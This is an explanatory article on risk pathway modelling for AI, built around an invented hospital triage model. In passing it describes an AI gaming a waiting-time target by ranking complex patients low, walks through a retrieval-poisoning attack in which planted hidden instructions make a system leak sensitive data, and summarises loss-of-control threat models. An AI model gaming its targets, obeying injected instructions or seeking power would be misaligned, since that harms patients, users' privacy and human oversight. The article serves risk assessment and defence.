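# Risk pathway modelling for AI: how analysts trace harm from a system's capabilities to people, society and the biosphere

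## What a risk pathway model is and why analysts build one

Risk pathway modelling is a way to work out how something about an artificial intelligence (AI) system could lead, step by step, to harm. Researchers have developed it since about 2024 for AI developers, outside evaluators and regulators, who have to decide whether a system is safe enough to use and which safeguards it needs. The result is a chain of causes and effects that others can inspect.

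In an invented example, two hundred hospitals use the same AI model for triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. The model reads a nurse's notes and places each patient in the queue, but it ranks older patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, too low when they have no fever. Staff trust the queue, so these patients wait for hours, and some die who would have lived with earlier treatment.

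Analysts can check every link in that chain by finding out whether the model ranks such patients too low, how often nurses overrule it, and what an hour's delay does to a septic patient. Because 200 hospitals share the model, a mistake that would have affected one hospital affects all of them at once.

### The basic terms

Harm is damage that actually occurs, in this case the deaths. A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to harm. The triage model is a hazard from the day a hospital switches it on, even if no septic patient comes in that week. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* makes the same distinction, using "AI incidents" for actual harms and "AI hazards" for potential ones.

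Risk combines the possible harms with how likely and how severe each one is. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, trace this usage to Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who in 1981 described risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Analysts can therefore list a hazard and its risk separately in an assessment. In one example from *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), the hazard is a language model whose text encodes bias against some groups, and the risk is "critical" because several people could be injured as a result.

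Four more terms come from *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), the main publication on this method from the non-profit Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA). A capability is something the system can do, such as reading notes and ranking patients. Domain knowledge is the information it has about a field, such as biology or computer security, where knowledge can do damage. An affordance is something the system's environment allows it to do. If the triage model can reorder the queue without a nurse's approval, that permission is an affordance. The same model would be much less dangerous if it could only print a suggestion. An impact domain is the part of individual life, society or the biosphere that is harmed. In this case, it is patients' bodies, and perhaps later the public's trust in hospitals.

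The separate terms are useful when danger comes from a combination. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a system whose strong logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a network could together let it plan a sophisticated attack. In their example, the system could not do this if it lacked any one of the three.

Authors place the hazard at different points in the pathway. Wisakanto and colleagues treat coding knowledge as a source and place the hazard just after it, for instance when the system gets past security controls. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats the dangerous capability itself as the hazard. Two analysts can therefore both be right when they draw the same chain with a different number of steps.

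### Between a test score and a list of risks

Most public evidence about AI systems consists of test scores, often on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Systems with the same score can cause very different amounts of harm. Suppose the triage model ranks 96 of 100 test patients as a senior nurse would. Staff will probably catch the four errors if they are mild and scattered. But if all four involve septic patients without a fever, and the department has stopped double-checking the queue, people will die.

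AI companies' safety policies have a similar gap. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that these policies set thresholds for what a model can do and attach safeguards to each one, but set no thresholds for the risk itself. Touzet and colleagues argue that developers have been treating a capability score as the output of a risk model, when it is an input.

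The damage an AI system could cause depends on the people involved, their targets and the defences in place, as well as on the capabilities that a test measures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways in which AI could make cyberattacks worse. It could raise the odds of success at one stage of an attack, allow more attempts in the same time, or bring in novices who would otherwise have lacked the skill. These call for different defences, and analysts cannot tell them apart from a single score on a hacking test.

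Scores are also weak evidence of safety. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) establish only a lower bound on what a system can do. If testers fail to draw out a dangerous ability, the system may lack it, or they may not have tried the right thing.

A list of risks, such as the MIT AI Risk Repository's catalogue of potential and observed risks, helps analysts avoid overlooking something. But an entry such as "overreliance on automated advice" doesn't give the order of events, so there is no obvious place to intervene. Chin similarly complains that prominent people express concern about human extinction from AI, but few accounts go step by step from what systems can do today to a catastrophe.

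A pathway model links a system's capabilities to the harms they could lead to. Murray and colleagues think it is useful even before anyone attaches numbers to it. It organizes scattered evidence, from benchmark results to incident reports, and shows where another test would reduce uncertainty most. It can also expose a bottleneck, a step that many routes to harm share. If every route from the triage model to a death runs through a queue that nobody reviews, then having a nurse sign off on each low ranking guards against all of them, including those that begin with blind spots nobody has found yet.

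### Pathway models, risk models and threat models

A pathway model on its own is qualitative. It sets out which event leads to which, and by what mechanism. A quantitative risk model adds probabilities and severities to the map. In its simplest form, Murray and colleagues calculate risk as a product:

risk = frequency of the triggering event × probability that the whole sequence follows × size of the resulting harm

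Suppose the triage model misranks five septic patients a year at each of 200 hospitals, causing 1,000 triggering events. If the delay kills one in 50 of these patients, the expected harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × 1 death, or 20 deaths a year. A health ministry would need the multiplication to know whether to expect two deaths or 200, and the map to know what to change. Real models rarely use such precise figures. Murray and colleagues use ranges, and Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands.

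Touzet and colleagues use the term "risk modeling" only for the combination of building scenarios and estimating their likelihood and harm. Others use it more loosely, and Chin finds no universally accepted definition. In finance, a risk model is mathematical and usually includes probability distributions, while the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses the term for a structured account of the pathways by which a risk might materialise. A company that reports having "modelled the risk" may therefore have produced a flowchart or a simulation. Chin chose the term "risk pathway modeling" for his own work to make clear that he was mapping pathways.

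The term "threat model" causes more confusion. In computer security it usually implies an attacker, and Touzet and colleagues keep that sense, defining threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling that deals with intentional harm. The sepsis case falls outside this definition because nobody intends those patients to wait. It would qualify if an extortionist tampered with the notes the model reads.

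Many writers don't limit threat modelling to harms caused by an attacker. CARMA's introduction to its method, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, uses "threat modeling" for the whole search for harm pathways, with or without an attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the threat models common among large developers as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, the last of which doesn't require an attacker.

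Researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, treat a risk model as part of a threat model, whereas Touzet and colleagues treat a threat model as one kind of risk model. Quinn and Pfau's glossary entry, *Threat Models (AI)*, defines a threat model as a story of how a risk plays out. Shah's *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment* divides that story into a "development model" of how very powerful AI comes about and a "risk model" of how it then leads to catastrophe.

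A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. It follows the order of an argument, while a pathway model follows the order of events. Murray and colleagues expect pathway models to supply evidence for safety cases. Methods borrowed from another field can lose important parts of the original practice. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who come from safety engineering, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers adopted the name "safety case" but left out much of the practice, above all the attention to a system's whole life from design to decommissioning. They note that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that tests are only one part of the case.

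### Where the method comes from

The earliest source of risk pathway modelling is probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely and how severe accidents are by working through the sequences of events that could produce them. It gained prominence in the Apollo space programme and spread to nuclear power, where the 1975 Reactor Safety Study applied it on a large scale. Its standard tools are the event tree, a diagram that branches forward from a starting event, and the fault tree, which works back from an accident to the combinations of causes behind it.

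Writers on AI catastrophe came to pathways largely through philosophy. Chin cites forerunners including a classification of routes to dangerous AI by timing and cause, and a model of the main pathways to a catastrophe from artificial superintelligence. One early model in the *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey by Google DeepMind's safety team, breaks the case for risk from power-seeking AI into a series of claims that must all hold, ending in the permanent disempowerment of humanity. The reviewers liked the format because it helps people estimate probabilities and find exactly where they disagree, but they noted that the model left out how such AI would come to exist. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) added a slower route, in which many smaller harms weaken connected systems until a modest shock makes them collapse. Jackson and colleagues observe that most of this literature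 offers no systematic way to compare the likelihood of different scenarios.

The two lines of work came together in 2024 and 2025. CARMA released a workbook for assessors in November 2024. In February 2025, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues published *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* for the research organisation SaferAI. They asked developers to write step-by-step scenarios of "risk pathways" and cited nuclear power and aviation as precedents. CARMA's paper named a method "risk pathway modeling" in April, and Chin took it up in September. In December, SaferAI published its quantitative methodology, along with *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applied it to AI-assisted cyberattacks.

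Wisakanto and colleagues at CARMA choose breadth, and would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI consider that approach systematic but worry that it leaves the analyst with an overwhelming number of scenarios to choose from. They model a few representative scenarios in depth, which covers fewer risks, and they do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market. The choice probably depends on the decision the model has to inform. A regulator looking for overlooked dangers needs the broad search, while a company deciding whether a particular safeguard is worth its cost needs numerical estimates. Regulators have begun to ask for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, report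 no consensus on what that is.

### Why AI fits the older methods badly

An engineer assessing a power plant can start with a parts list. Pumps, valves and breakers have known or estimated failure rates, and a diagram shows how they connect. If a pump fails once in 1,000 demands, and an independent backup fails equally often, both will fail together about once in a million demands.

A modern AI model has no such list. Its behaviour comes from billions of numerical values fitted to data during training, and Touzet and colleagues stress that even its developers have no complete blueprint of its internal logic. Nobody can remove the sepsis-ranking component from the triage model and test it separately until it fails.

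The uses of AI systems are also open-ended. Classical risk assessment relies on engineers being able to name most failures in advance, which Jackson and colleagues consider a poor match for systems that take on almost any task in almost any setting. A reactor's use is fixed, but if the triage model runs on a general language model, a tired doctor may well start asking it about drug doses.

Failure statistics also assume that a system stays the same, but an AI system's behaviour can shift with further training or a new release, and an advanced system might alter itself. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the assessor's job to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. When the vendor updates the triage model, the safety record at all 200 hospitals describes the previous version.

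Unlike a reactor, an AI system can cause harm without malfunctioning, by succeeding at something people do not want. A list of malfunctions would miss such harm.

The older methods still have some value. Wisakanto and colleagues place the hardest problems at the two ends of the chain, inside the AI system and out in society, and find the middle, where the system meets its immediate surroundings, easier to understand. In the triage example, it may remain unclear why the model misranks a patient or how a scandal affects public trust, but hospitals can measure how often nurses overrule the queue and how long septic patients wait. For the harder parts, CARMA's approach is to estimate in coarse bands, often a factor of ten wide, and to write down the assumptions behind each estimate so that others can challenge them.

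### The order of the analyst's tasks

The analyst first sets the scope, specifying the version of the triage model, the hospitals and the period to be covered, then looks for starting points among the system's capabilities, knowledge and affordances. From each promising starting point, the analyst traces a chain of events forward to a harm. The analyst also works backward from the harms that would matter most, to see what would have to be true for them to happen. The next step is to give the chain a formal structure, such as an event tree, which shows where events could branch. The analyst then models how the harm might spread from one emergency department to 200, and perhaps to patients who stop coming in.

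After mapping the pathways, the analyst estimates the risk. In CARMA's procedure, assessors judge the severity of each harm and then its likelihood. SaferAI adds a baseline, which is the risk without AI. Before any hospital had a triage model, some septic patients died because they waited too long, and those deaths should not count against the triage model. The analyst then combines the pathways, compares safeguards and checks the risk model against whatever evidence exists. When the vendor updates the triage model, the analyst has to repeat parts of this work.

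## Setting the scope and finding where harm could start

Before looking for ways the triage model could cause harm, the analyst has to decide what counts as the triage model. Assessors using CARMA's method record these decisions in a workbook, a spreadsheet that takes them through each step. They enter the system's name and version, the period the assessment covers, how much access they had, and what they assume about the system's tools, surroundings and safeguards. Wisakanto and colleagues let them assess anything from a single build to a whole product series, including versions that don't exist yet. An assessment of a single build is easier to support with tests, but it no longer applies once the vendor ships an update.

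Changing any of these choices can change the estimate. The earlier figure of 20 deaths a year across all 200 hospitals becomes 100 over five years, or 0.1 for a single hospital over one year. If a nurse reviews every low ranking and catches 80% of the errors in time, the yearly figure for all 200 hospitals falls to four. A vendor, a hospital director and a health minister could therefore give different but correct figures for the same software.

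A rare event is more likely to happen at least once over a longer period. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the model's servers fail and all 200 departments lose their queues at once. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one failure in five years is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

A clean result is more trustworthy when the assessor has more access to the system. An assessor who can only enter invented patients and read the rankings may find nothing wrong. With access to the model's weights, the numerical values that training produced, the same assessor could retrain the model slightly to see whether a hidden ability appears. Vendors of closed commercial systems often don't allow this, and Wisakanto and colleagues count the restriction among the main limits on an assessment's quality.

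The analyst also needs to state the conditions in which the system is supposed to behave properly. *Toward comprehensive risk assessments* calls this description the "operational design domain", a term borrowed from automated driving. For the triage model, the conditions might be adult patients, notes in English and a nurse on duty. The analyst can then ask what happens outside those conditions, such as when the patient is a child.

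Analysts may leave out some risks if they limit the scope to settings where the evidence is good. Wisakanto and colleagues see this danger in safety cases, which may be written for a convenient setting narrower than the real one. If the scope covers only triage, for example, nobody will assess what could happen when a tired doctor asks the model about drug doses.

### A map of possible starting points

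In older forms of probabilistic risk assessment, analysts often begin by assuming an initiating event, such as a failed pump. *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* gives some equivalents for AI: a hostile user gets past the safeguards, retraining changes the system's behaviour, or the system makes up an important fact. CARMA's assessors work through the system's properties to find events that nobody has thought of.

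Analysts use a taxonomy with five levels of detail and four categories: capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances and impact domains. Each pathway starts from a source aspect in one of the first three categories and ends in an impact domain. Wisakanto and colleagues derived the categories from what any system needs to perceive, process and affect its surroundings, so the taxonomy shouldn't depend on today's technology.

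| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aspect category | One of the four broad categories | Affordances |
| Aspect group | A major subdivision | Operational affordances |
| Aspect | A specific characteristic | Access control |
| Hazard cluster | A set of related hazards | Changes to patient care without approval |
| Hazard | One hazard in its setting | The model moves a septic patient down the queue and no nurse sees the change |

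The first three examples come from the taxonomy. The other two are entries that an assessor might add for the triage model.

*A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*, on the method's website, PRA for AI, lists 61 aspects: 32 capabilities (from deductive reasoning to multilinguality), five areas of high-risk knowledge, six affordances and 18 impact domains. Some aspects overlap, which the designers allowed because real risks cross category boundaries.

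The two lowest levels remain largely unpublished. Wisakanto and colleagues listed a full paper on the taxonomy (first author Richard Mallah) as forthcoming in 2025, but it does not appear to have come out by December 2026. PRA for AI planned to add hazard clusters to the workbook in June 2025, yet in February 2026 the website still showed only the top three levels. Outsiders therefore can't check why reasoning has eight aspects while all of physical science and engineering has one, and assessors have to supply most of the hazards themselves.

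### Three ways to search one system

In bottleneck analysis, the assessor looks for the level at which a new kind of harm becomes possible. The assessor takes one aspect at a time and imagines it at the highest level the system could plausibly reach within the agreed scope, holding everything else fixed. (This is a different sense of "bottleneck" from the step that many pathways share.)

At present, the triage model's only tool lets it reorder the queue, so a patient it ranks too low waits longer in a building full of doctors. If the vendor's next module also lets it order blood tests and send patients home, a septic patient could be sent home by mistake, even though the model is no worse at recognising sepsis. Raising the model's knowledge of engineering instead would change little, so the assessor can leave that aspect until later.

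Wisakanto and colleagues describe each capability on a scale from 1 to 9 so that assessors can picture its higher levels. On the scale for "world model richness", a system at level 3 can simulate the direct consequences of its own outputs, and one at level 6 can model what other intelligent agents will do. A hospital triage model at level 6, for example, might predict which nurses will overrule it. Level 8 extends to "transcendent or alternate planes of existence", which is of little use in assessing a hospital system.

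Assessors can also treat an impact domain as the bottleneck by asking how vulnerable the people or institutions in it could become. For example, a tolerable triage model becomes dangerous, without any change to the software, if staff cuts mean that nobody double-checks the queue any more.

Competence and incompetence analysis divides harms into those caused by a system succeeding and those caused by it failing. The missed sepsis cases are failures. As an example of a harmful success, suppose that managers have told the vendor to reduce average waiting times. The model learns that patients with complicated conditions hold up the queue, ranks them low, and meets its target.

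The two can combine. If waiting times do fall, staff will trust the model more and check it less, so its failure to recognise sepsis will do more harm than it would in a model that was mediocre at everything.

Harmful successes are harder to test for than failures. A measure such as accuracy records how often a system fails at its task, but there is no equivalent score for all the unwanted things it might do well. Wisakanto and colleagues expect these successes to cause the larger harms from advanced systems, though their examples of the most severe harms also include failures, such as an AI adviser on geopolitics that overlooks a crucial possibility and leads society into catastrophe. For a narrow system like the triage model, failure may well be the bigger worry.

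Bottleneck analysis changes one aspect at a time, so it misses harms that need two aspects to change together. In interaction analysis, the assessor looks for these harms by taking a pair of aspects and asking whether together they open a new pathway, make an existing one worse, or change its character.

Using the same model at many hospitals makes errors from its sepsis blind spot both more common and harder to detect. A rise in sepsis deaths at one hospital would stand out against its neighbours' figures, but when 200 hospitals use the model, the rate rises at all of them and none looks unusual.

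An analyst might consider three features together, such as a model's use across many hospitals, its permission to reorder the patient queue, and its regular retraining on hospital records. Patients whom the model ranks low are diagnosed late or not at all, so the records make them look less urgent than they were, and the next version is trained on those records. Without retraining, the error would not grow. If a nurse had to approve each ranking, the nurse's corrections would enter the data. If only one hospital used the model, records from other hospitals would contradict its rankings.

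### Why nobody can check every combination

The taxonomy has 43 source aspects, counting capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances together. The number of combinations grows quickly:

pairs = 43 × 42 / 2 = 903

triples = 43 × 42 × 41 / 6 = 12,341

The 43 single aspects, together with their pairs and triples, make 13,287 possible starting points. Each could lead to any of 18 impact domains, which gives 239,166 combinations of a start and an end. An assessor who spent one hour on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 120 years. Allowing combinations of any number of aspects would raise the starting points to almost nine trillion. These figures leave out the individual hazards under each aspect.

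Working with groups of source aspects makes the job manageable, since the seven groups form only 21 pairs. For combinations of three or more, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend collecting known and imagined threats instead of going through every combination. This search covers only some of the combinations, so its quality depends on where the assessor looks for threats.

### What other lists tend to miss

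Published lists of risks can suggest entries for the taxonomy's lower levels. Lists from public authorities usually begin with what the authority wants to protect. The Council of Europe's assessment method, for example, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which Wisakanto and colleagues place mainly under impact domains. An assessor who starts from such a list knows what could be harmed but still has to find out what in the system could cause the harm.

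The authority's purpose also affects which risks are listed. US securities law requires companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared such disclosures with 1,901 AI incidents. In half of the cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident and did not do so in its next filing. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to things like the information ecosystem or the democratic process. In one case, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and neither of the filings compared mentioned that type of risk. The true gap may be wider, because almost half of the valid matches between incidents and disclosures relied on a general sentence about the company's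 AI.

Incident databases are useful because they record harm that really happened. Allmendinger and colleagues found 9,001 incidents since 2016 in three public databases, though each database defines an incident differently. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the matched incidents, so most records depend on someone else noticing. The sepsis deaths might go unnoticed, because older patients die in emergency departments every day and few relatives would think to blame the order of the queue. The databases also leave out harms that haven't happened yet. The most useful collections for tracing pathways record the cause as well as the harm. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, for example, linked types of generative AI failure to harms in 499 publicly reported incidents.

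The MIT AI Risk Repository is much broader. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks, and the team continues to add more. But the repository includes only risks that already appear in a framework. Reviews of research are similarly limited to risks that researchers have already written about. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) draws its 13 categories from 86 papers and describes itself as a snapshot of the academic literature.

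Ordinary users notice other problems. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) lists those discussed on Reddit, including dependency on AI and floods of unlabelled AI content. The paper compares this list with the MIT categories and finds that it omits the welfare of AI systems and only partly covers dangerous capabilities, seemingly because people post about what they have experienced.

Catalogues from mature fields offer more detail. MITRE ATT&CK, for example, lists techniques that computer attackers use, including phishing, the use of fake messages to get into a system. Wisakanto and colleagues show how an assessor could derive an AI hazard from this entry, in which the system writes a tailored message for each victim. But because the catalogue covers only attacks, it might lead an analyst of the triage model to consider a forged referral note but not the missing fever.

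Auditors' lists come closer to that kind of problem. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) draws on audits of more than fifty systems, including models that predict when a patient will deteriorate. It describes its structure as "a residue of practice", most developed in the sectors its auditors have seen most often.

### How far to search

CARMA has eleven protocols for assessments of different depth, called assessment maturity levels (AMLs), each with a three-digit code. A first digit of 0 means assessors judge whole aspect groups, 1 means they also consider the aspects inside each group, and 2 means they assess every aspect separately. A middle digit of 2 adds interaction analysis, and a final 1 adds an analysis of how harm spreads. AML-008, a quick look at a limited range of groups, is an exception to this numbering. For a standard assessment, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend AML-120,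 which covers groups, the aspects within them and interactions.

The choice is largely about how to spend limited time. With 200 hours, a team could give each of the ten aspect groups 20 hours, or each of the 61 aspects a little over three. For the triage model, the team would probably find from a quick pass over all ten groups that most of the danger lies in affordances and a few capabilities, and could spend the remaining time there. There is no fixed stopping point, so before moving to the next aspect, assessors write down why they think they have sampled enough.

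A search can go wrong even when the assessor follows every step. One warning sign is that it turns up only famous risks. Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to look beyond these, but they also advise using prominent threat models to decide which pathways to examine first, which may pull the search back towards famous risks. If the list for the triage model consists of bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the assessor has drawn it from general reading about AI risk and not from the system itself. A simple test is to replace the system's name with another. If every entry still makes sense, the list is too general.

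Allmendinger and colleagues recount a similar change in cybersecurity. Earlier studies found that the risks companies disclosed were associated with later breaches, but the link weakened after official guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose cybersecurity risks whether or not they were particularly exposed.

An assessor may also stay too close to the workbook's examples. One example, for reasoning, is an AI system that discovers a new scam, which criminals use to steal about $20 million. An assessor who then enters a hospital scam of about the same size has probably adapted the example instead of thinking independently. PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* lists this anchoring among the method's weaknesses. Assessors can reduce it by writing their own list before they read the examples.

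Broad categories can make a poor search look complete. When Allmendinger and colleagues sorted risks into 24 types, companies had missed 50% of the incidents. The figure fell to 42% with seven broad domains and to 26% when any mention of harm from AI counted as a match, although the filings were the same. In the triage assessment, an entry for "medical error" would appear to cover the septic patients even if nobody had thought to test the model on a patient without a fever.

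## Writing the chain from cause to harm, in both directions

The search gives the analyst a list of hazards, such as "the model ranks septic patients too low if they have no fever". The analyst then needs to trace a chain of events from each hazard back to a cause in the system and forward to a harm. Wisakanto and colleagues build these chains from six elements, which they illustrate with an attack on an AI system that answers questions by searching a collection of stored documents.

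The chain begins with a source aspect, here the system's ability to manage its own data, which lets it add outside documents to the collection. This leads almost directly to a hazard, which is that an attacker could slip in a document containing false information or hidden instructions. An intermediate step is a state the risk passes through before it reaches the harm. Here, the system processes the attacker's document and stores it with the others.

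A propagation operator is the mechanism that carries risk from one state to the next, sometimes increasing it. The stored document has no effect until someone asks an ordinary question and the system retrieves it, along with its hidden instructions. The system then forwards sensitive data to an outsider, which is the hazard immediately before the harm. The chain ends in an impact domain, in this case individuals' privacy and security, where the harm is a breach of confidentiality.

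Steps and operators can be hard to tell apart. Retrieving a document is both an event and a mechanism, so another analyst could reasonably write it as a second intermediate step and name the mechanism "adversarial exploitation", which is also one of Wisakanto and colleagues' examples.

Writing down a hazard at each end of the pathway is useful because different people can usually act on each one. The developer could stop the system from accepting unvetted documents, and the organisation using it could stop it from sending data outside. In a longer pathway, the two hazards may be years apart. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a microbe that an AI system optimised for farming, which later crowds out native organisms and disrupts the nutrient cycle. By then, the developer may have no way to help.

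### Following the triage model forward

The triage model worked well until an update from its vendor introduced the sepsis fault. The vendor's tests missed the fault, which is easy to do when a condition is rare. If each emergency department sees 50,000 patients a year, the five whom the model misranks there are one in 10,000. A random sample of 100 test patients has about a 1% chance of including any of them.

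All 200 hospitals install the update. At one of them, an 81-year-old woman with sepsis comes in tired and confused, with a normal temperature. The model puts her near the bottom of the queue. The nurse leaves her there because the queue is usually right, and the woman waits for hours while her organs begin to fail. Across the 200 hospitals, the model misranks 1,000 such patients a year, and the delays kill 20 of them.

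| Element | In the triage example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The model's ability to rank patients by urgency |
| Hazard next to the source | The updated version ranks older septic patients without a fever too low |
| Intermediate steps | The vendor's tests miss the fault; hospitals install the update; a nurse accepts the low ranking; the patient waits |
| Propagation operator | Correlation: 200 hospitals run the same version, so they all make the same mistake |
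| Hazard next to the harm | Sepsis goes untreated for hours |
| Impact domain | Patients' bodies |

Wisakanto and colleagues call this forward chaining and suggest event trees as an aid. Forward chaining suits new systems because it doesn't depend on a record of past harm.

### Working back from the deaths

Backward chaining starts from the woman's death. For her to die, her sepsis had to go untreated for hours. That required both a low place in the queue and nobody noticing that she was getting worse while she waited. The forward trace explains her place in the queue but leaves out the failure to notice her decline.

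Nurses in these hospitals recheck waiting patients' pulse and blood pressure at intervals, so they should have caught the sepsis from her falling blood pressure. The analyst finds that they missed it because a hospital rule sets the interval by the patient's rank in the queue. Nurses check patients near the top every 15 minutes and patients near the bottom every four hours. The wrong ranking therefore delays both the doctor and the check that would have exposed the mistake.

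An analyst tracing forward from the model could easily miss this step, because the rule is hospital policy and appears nowhere in the software. Finding it also suggests a simple safeguard, checking every older patient once an hour regardless of rank.

Working backward can miss harms too, because it starts from those that someone has already recorded or imagined. Suppose the same update also moves young people with a mild fever up the queue, and doctors order unnecessary blood tests as a result. An analyst who starts from deaths will miss this harm because nobody dies from it. Working backward also picks up baseline deaths, such as those of septic patients who waited because every bed was full.

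Wisakanto and colleagues use backward tracing partly to check whether the forward traces have missed anything. In one of their examples, mass manipulation of society would require advanced modelling of human psychology, which in turn would require sophisticated reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour. An assessor who had examined those two capabilities separately would then have a reason to examine them together.

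### Chin's models of catastrophic risks

Chin uses a simpler scheme for six catastrophic risks. Each has a hazard, an event that releases it and a consequence. Three of the six (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control) are there because leading AI companies already test for the capabilities behind them. The others differ from these in kind and have gained credibility as catastrophic threats. One of them, environmental risk, starts from energy-hungry data centres. The other five look like this:

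| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A model with capabilities in these fields | Someone releases a dangerous agent | Mass injury and death |
| Cyber offence | A model with offensive cyber capabilities | Someone, or an AI, carries out a cyberattack | Damage to critical infrastructure, disrupted supply chains, more international conflict |
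| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI creates bioweapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
| Gradual loss of control | AIs with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | Humans lose autonomy |
| Geopolitical risk | A destabilised geopolitical environment | Could be anything | International conflict and war |

Chin then expands each row into a flowchart of one possible scenario. In the flowchart for gradual loss of control, AI systems become good at many tasks, come into wide use, and displace people from jobs that pay enough to live on. Those people can no longer afford basic necessities and lose control over their own lives. Chin sees little opportunity to intervene at the start of this chain, because most people want capable AI. He places the safeguards later, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

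Each risk also has a historical parallel. For gradual loss of control, it is the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share indices lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded, all within half an hour. Automated trading had been spreading for years before it failed within minutes. The crash fits Chin's definition of the risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken a system until one event triggers a catastrophe, but it is much weaker evidence for a chain about jobs and wages.

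Chin also describes the risks along seven dimensions:

- **Intent:** whether anyone means to cause harm.
- **Competency:** whether the AI does harm by succeeding or by failing.
- **Entity:** whether humans, AI systems or both are acting.
- **Polarity:** whether the harm comes from one agent or from several interacting.
- **Linearity:** whether causes follow one another in sequence or feed back on each other.
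- **Reach:** whether the harm stays with those involved or spills over to others.
- **Order:** whether the harm is a direct effect or a reaction to an earlier one, as when mass unemployment leads to political instability.

The dimensions suggest general kinds of safeguard. For example, developers can check who their customers are to guard against intentional harm, while unintentional harm calls for investigating what went wrong. The flowcharts show where a safeguard would fit in a particular scenario.

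The labels depend heavily on judgement, as Chin acknowledges. Chin labels the competency and order of gradual loss of control "variable" in the main discussion, but lists it as competent and first-order in the closing summary. Chin also labels the reach of a biological attack "internalized", meaning that the harm falls mostly on those directly involved, although most victims would be bystanders.

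### What makes a good step

Wisakanto and colleagues describe each link in a chain as "a discrete transformation", such as a change in the system's state or the crossing of a critical threshold. To be useful, a step should also be observable. "Staff come to trust the queue" is hard to check, but a hospital can count how many low rankings its nurses overrule. In one example from Wisakanto and colleagues, a laboratory makes a new DNA sequence from an AI system's specifications without a safety review, and an inspector could check whether the paperwork for a review exists. The event in Chin's geopolitical pathway doesn't meet this standard because it could be anything. Chin concedes that hazards and events are harder to specify for this risk.

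Each step should also describe something that might not happen. "The nurse leaves the patient where the model ranked her" is a useful step because the nurse might move her up. "The patient is at risk from the model's error" only repeats that the model ranked her too low. Analysts can test a step by finishing the sentence "this would not happen if...". If they can't think of a sensible ending, they can probably delete the step.

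Finally, a step should name who or what acts. "Rollout of the update" leaves out who decides when to install it. If the vendor installs the update remotely, the fault reaches all 200 hospitals overnight, but if each hospital's IT department decides when to install it, the slower ones may hear about the problem before they do.

The right number of steps depends on the pathway. Wisakanto and colleagues expect direct technical harms to need fewer steps than harms that travel through society. Splitting a step makes sense where someone else could intervene or where the evidence comes from a different source. For instance, "Staff follow the model's advice" covers several situations. A nurse may disagree with a ranking but have no time to change it, or may change it and then have the software move the patient back down. Extra staff would help with the lack of time but wouldn't stop the software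 from reversing the change. There is no point in splitting a step in which the model calculates a score and then sorts the queue by it, because nobody could intervene between the two.

Very fine steps can distort the estimate. Suppose one step in a chain really has a 50% chance of happening, and an analyst divides it into ten smaller ones. Each seems likely, so the analyst gives each of them 80%, assuming that the previous ones have happened:

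0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, or 11%

Each small step would need a probability of about 93% to bring the overall probability back to 50%. Few people can tell 80% from 93% by feel, so the result depends heavily on the number of steps.

### How chains go wrong

Some chains skip most of the steps between a capability and a catastrophe. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise AI companies' safety policies for often inferring danger from a capability without justifying the steps in between. Their own short illustration of forward chaining has a similar gap. It runs from advanced reasoning to the exploitation of a security flaw, then to disrupted infrastructure and harm to society. But an attacker who gets into a power company's email, for example, still has to reach the controls, and the company's engineers may be able to keep the power on by hand.

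Sudden loss of control is harder to trace. Chin notes that people who warn about it usually don't describe a physical route to extinction, because they assume catastrophe is the default outcome once a misaligned superintelligence exists. They concentrate on preventing such a system or aligning it with human preferences. The exact route may not matter much for that purpose, but it does matter when deciding whether a later safeguard, such as tighter control of laboratories, would help.

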